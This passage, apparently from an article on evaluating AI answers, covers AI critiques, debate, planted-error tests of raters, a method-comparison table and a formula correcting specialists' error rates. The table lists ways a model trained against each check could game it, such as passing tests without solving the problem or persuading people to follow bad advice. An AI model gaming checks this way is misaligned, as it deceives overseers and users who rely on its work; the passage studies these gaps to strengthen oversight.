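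A critic can also reject a flawed answer without finding the flaw. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 96% of the flawed science answers but correctly identified the first error in only 53%. Its other rejections could have led a rater to the right verdict for the wrong reason, and those critiques may have read as well as the accurate ones.

Some researchers have two models debate an answer in front of a judge, so that each can expose the other's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues cite experiments in which judges did better after a debate than after hearing from one model. They warn that this advantage may shrink on harder questions, where an uncertain judge may rely more on shortcuts such as a preference for fluent arguments, but their own experiments did not test this.

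A developer can test whether critiques help raters by planting errors in some answers and showing the same answers to raters with and without critiques. She has to count the good answers they reject as well as the bad ones they accept, because critiques could make raters more suspicious of every answer without improving their judgment.

### Choosing and combining the methods

The methods differ in what they cost and where they work. They also leave different openings for a model trained to satisfy them.

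| Method | Main cost | Suitable tasks | What a model could learn instead of being useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Experts to write or confirm each error | Tasks with errors that experts can agree on | To make kinds of error that nobody planted |
| Specialised judges | Human labels to test each judge, then little per answer | Long reasoning with familiar kinds of mistake | To avoid the listed flaws and make others |
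| Running or carrying out the answer | Minutes for code, weeks for a research project | Code, plans and experiments | To pass the tests without solving the problem |
| Asking whether people used it | A follow-up with each person | Advice and feedback | To persuade people to follow bad advice |
| Formal proof | Writing the statement and proof, then little to check | Mathematics and exact properties of software | To prove an easier statement |
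| Rating again with more resources | Expert time, but only for a sample | Most tasks that experts can judge | To convince the experts too |
| AI critiques | Little per answer, plus time to check objections | Tasks where raters can verify an objection | To make errors that the critic misses |

A company with a medical chatbot can't use formal proof, and it may have to wait years to learn how patients fared. It could combine two of the other methods by having specialists re-rate a sample of answers, with some known good and bad answers mixed in. The known answers show how often the specialists make mistakes, which allows a correction:

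share of wrong answers = (share rejected − false alarms) ÷ (share of errors caught − false alarms)

Suppose the specialists reject 30% of the chatbot's answers. Among answers already known to be right or wrong, they catch 75% of the wrong ones and reject 5% of the right ones. The estimated share of wrong answers from the chatbot is (0.30 − 0.05) ÷ (0.75 − 0.05), or about 36%. This assumes the chatbot's own errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones. If the specialists catch only half of the chatbot's errors, the same 30% rejection rate means about 56% of its answers are wrong. Planted errors should therefore be real mistakes by the same chatbot wherever possible, and should come from questions as hard as the ones its users ask.
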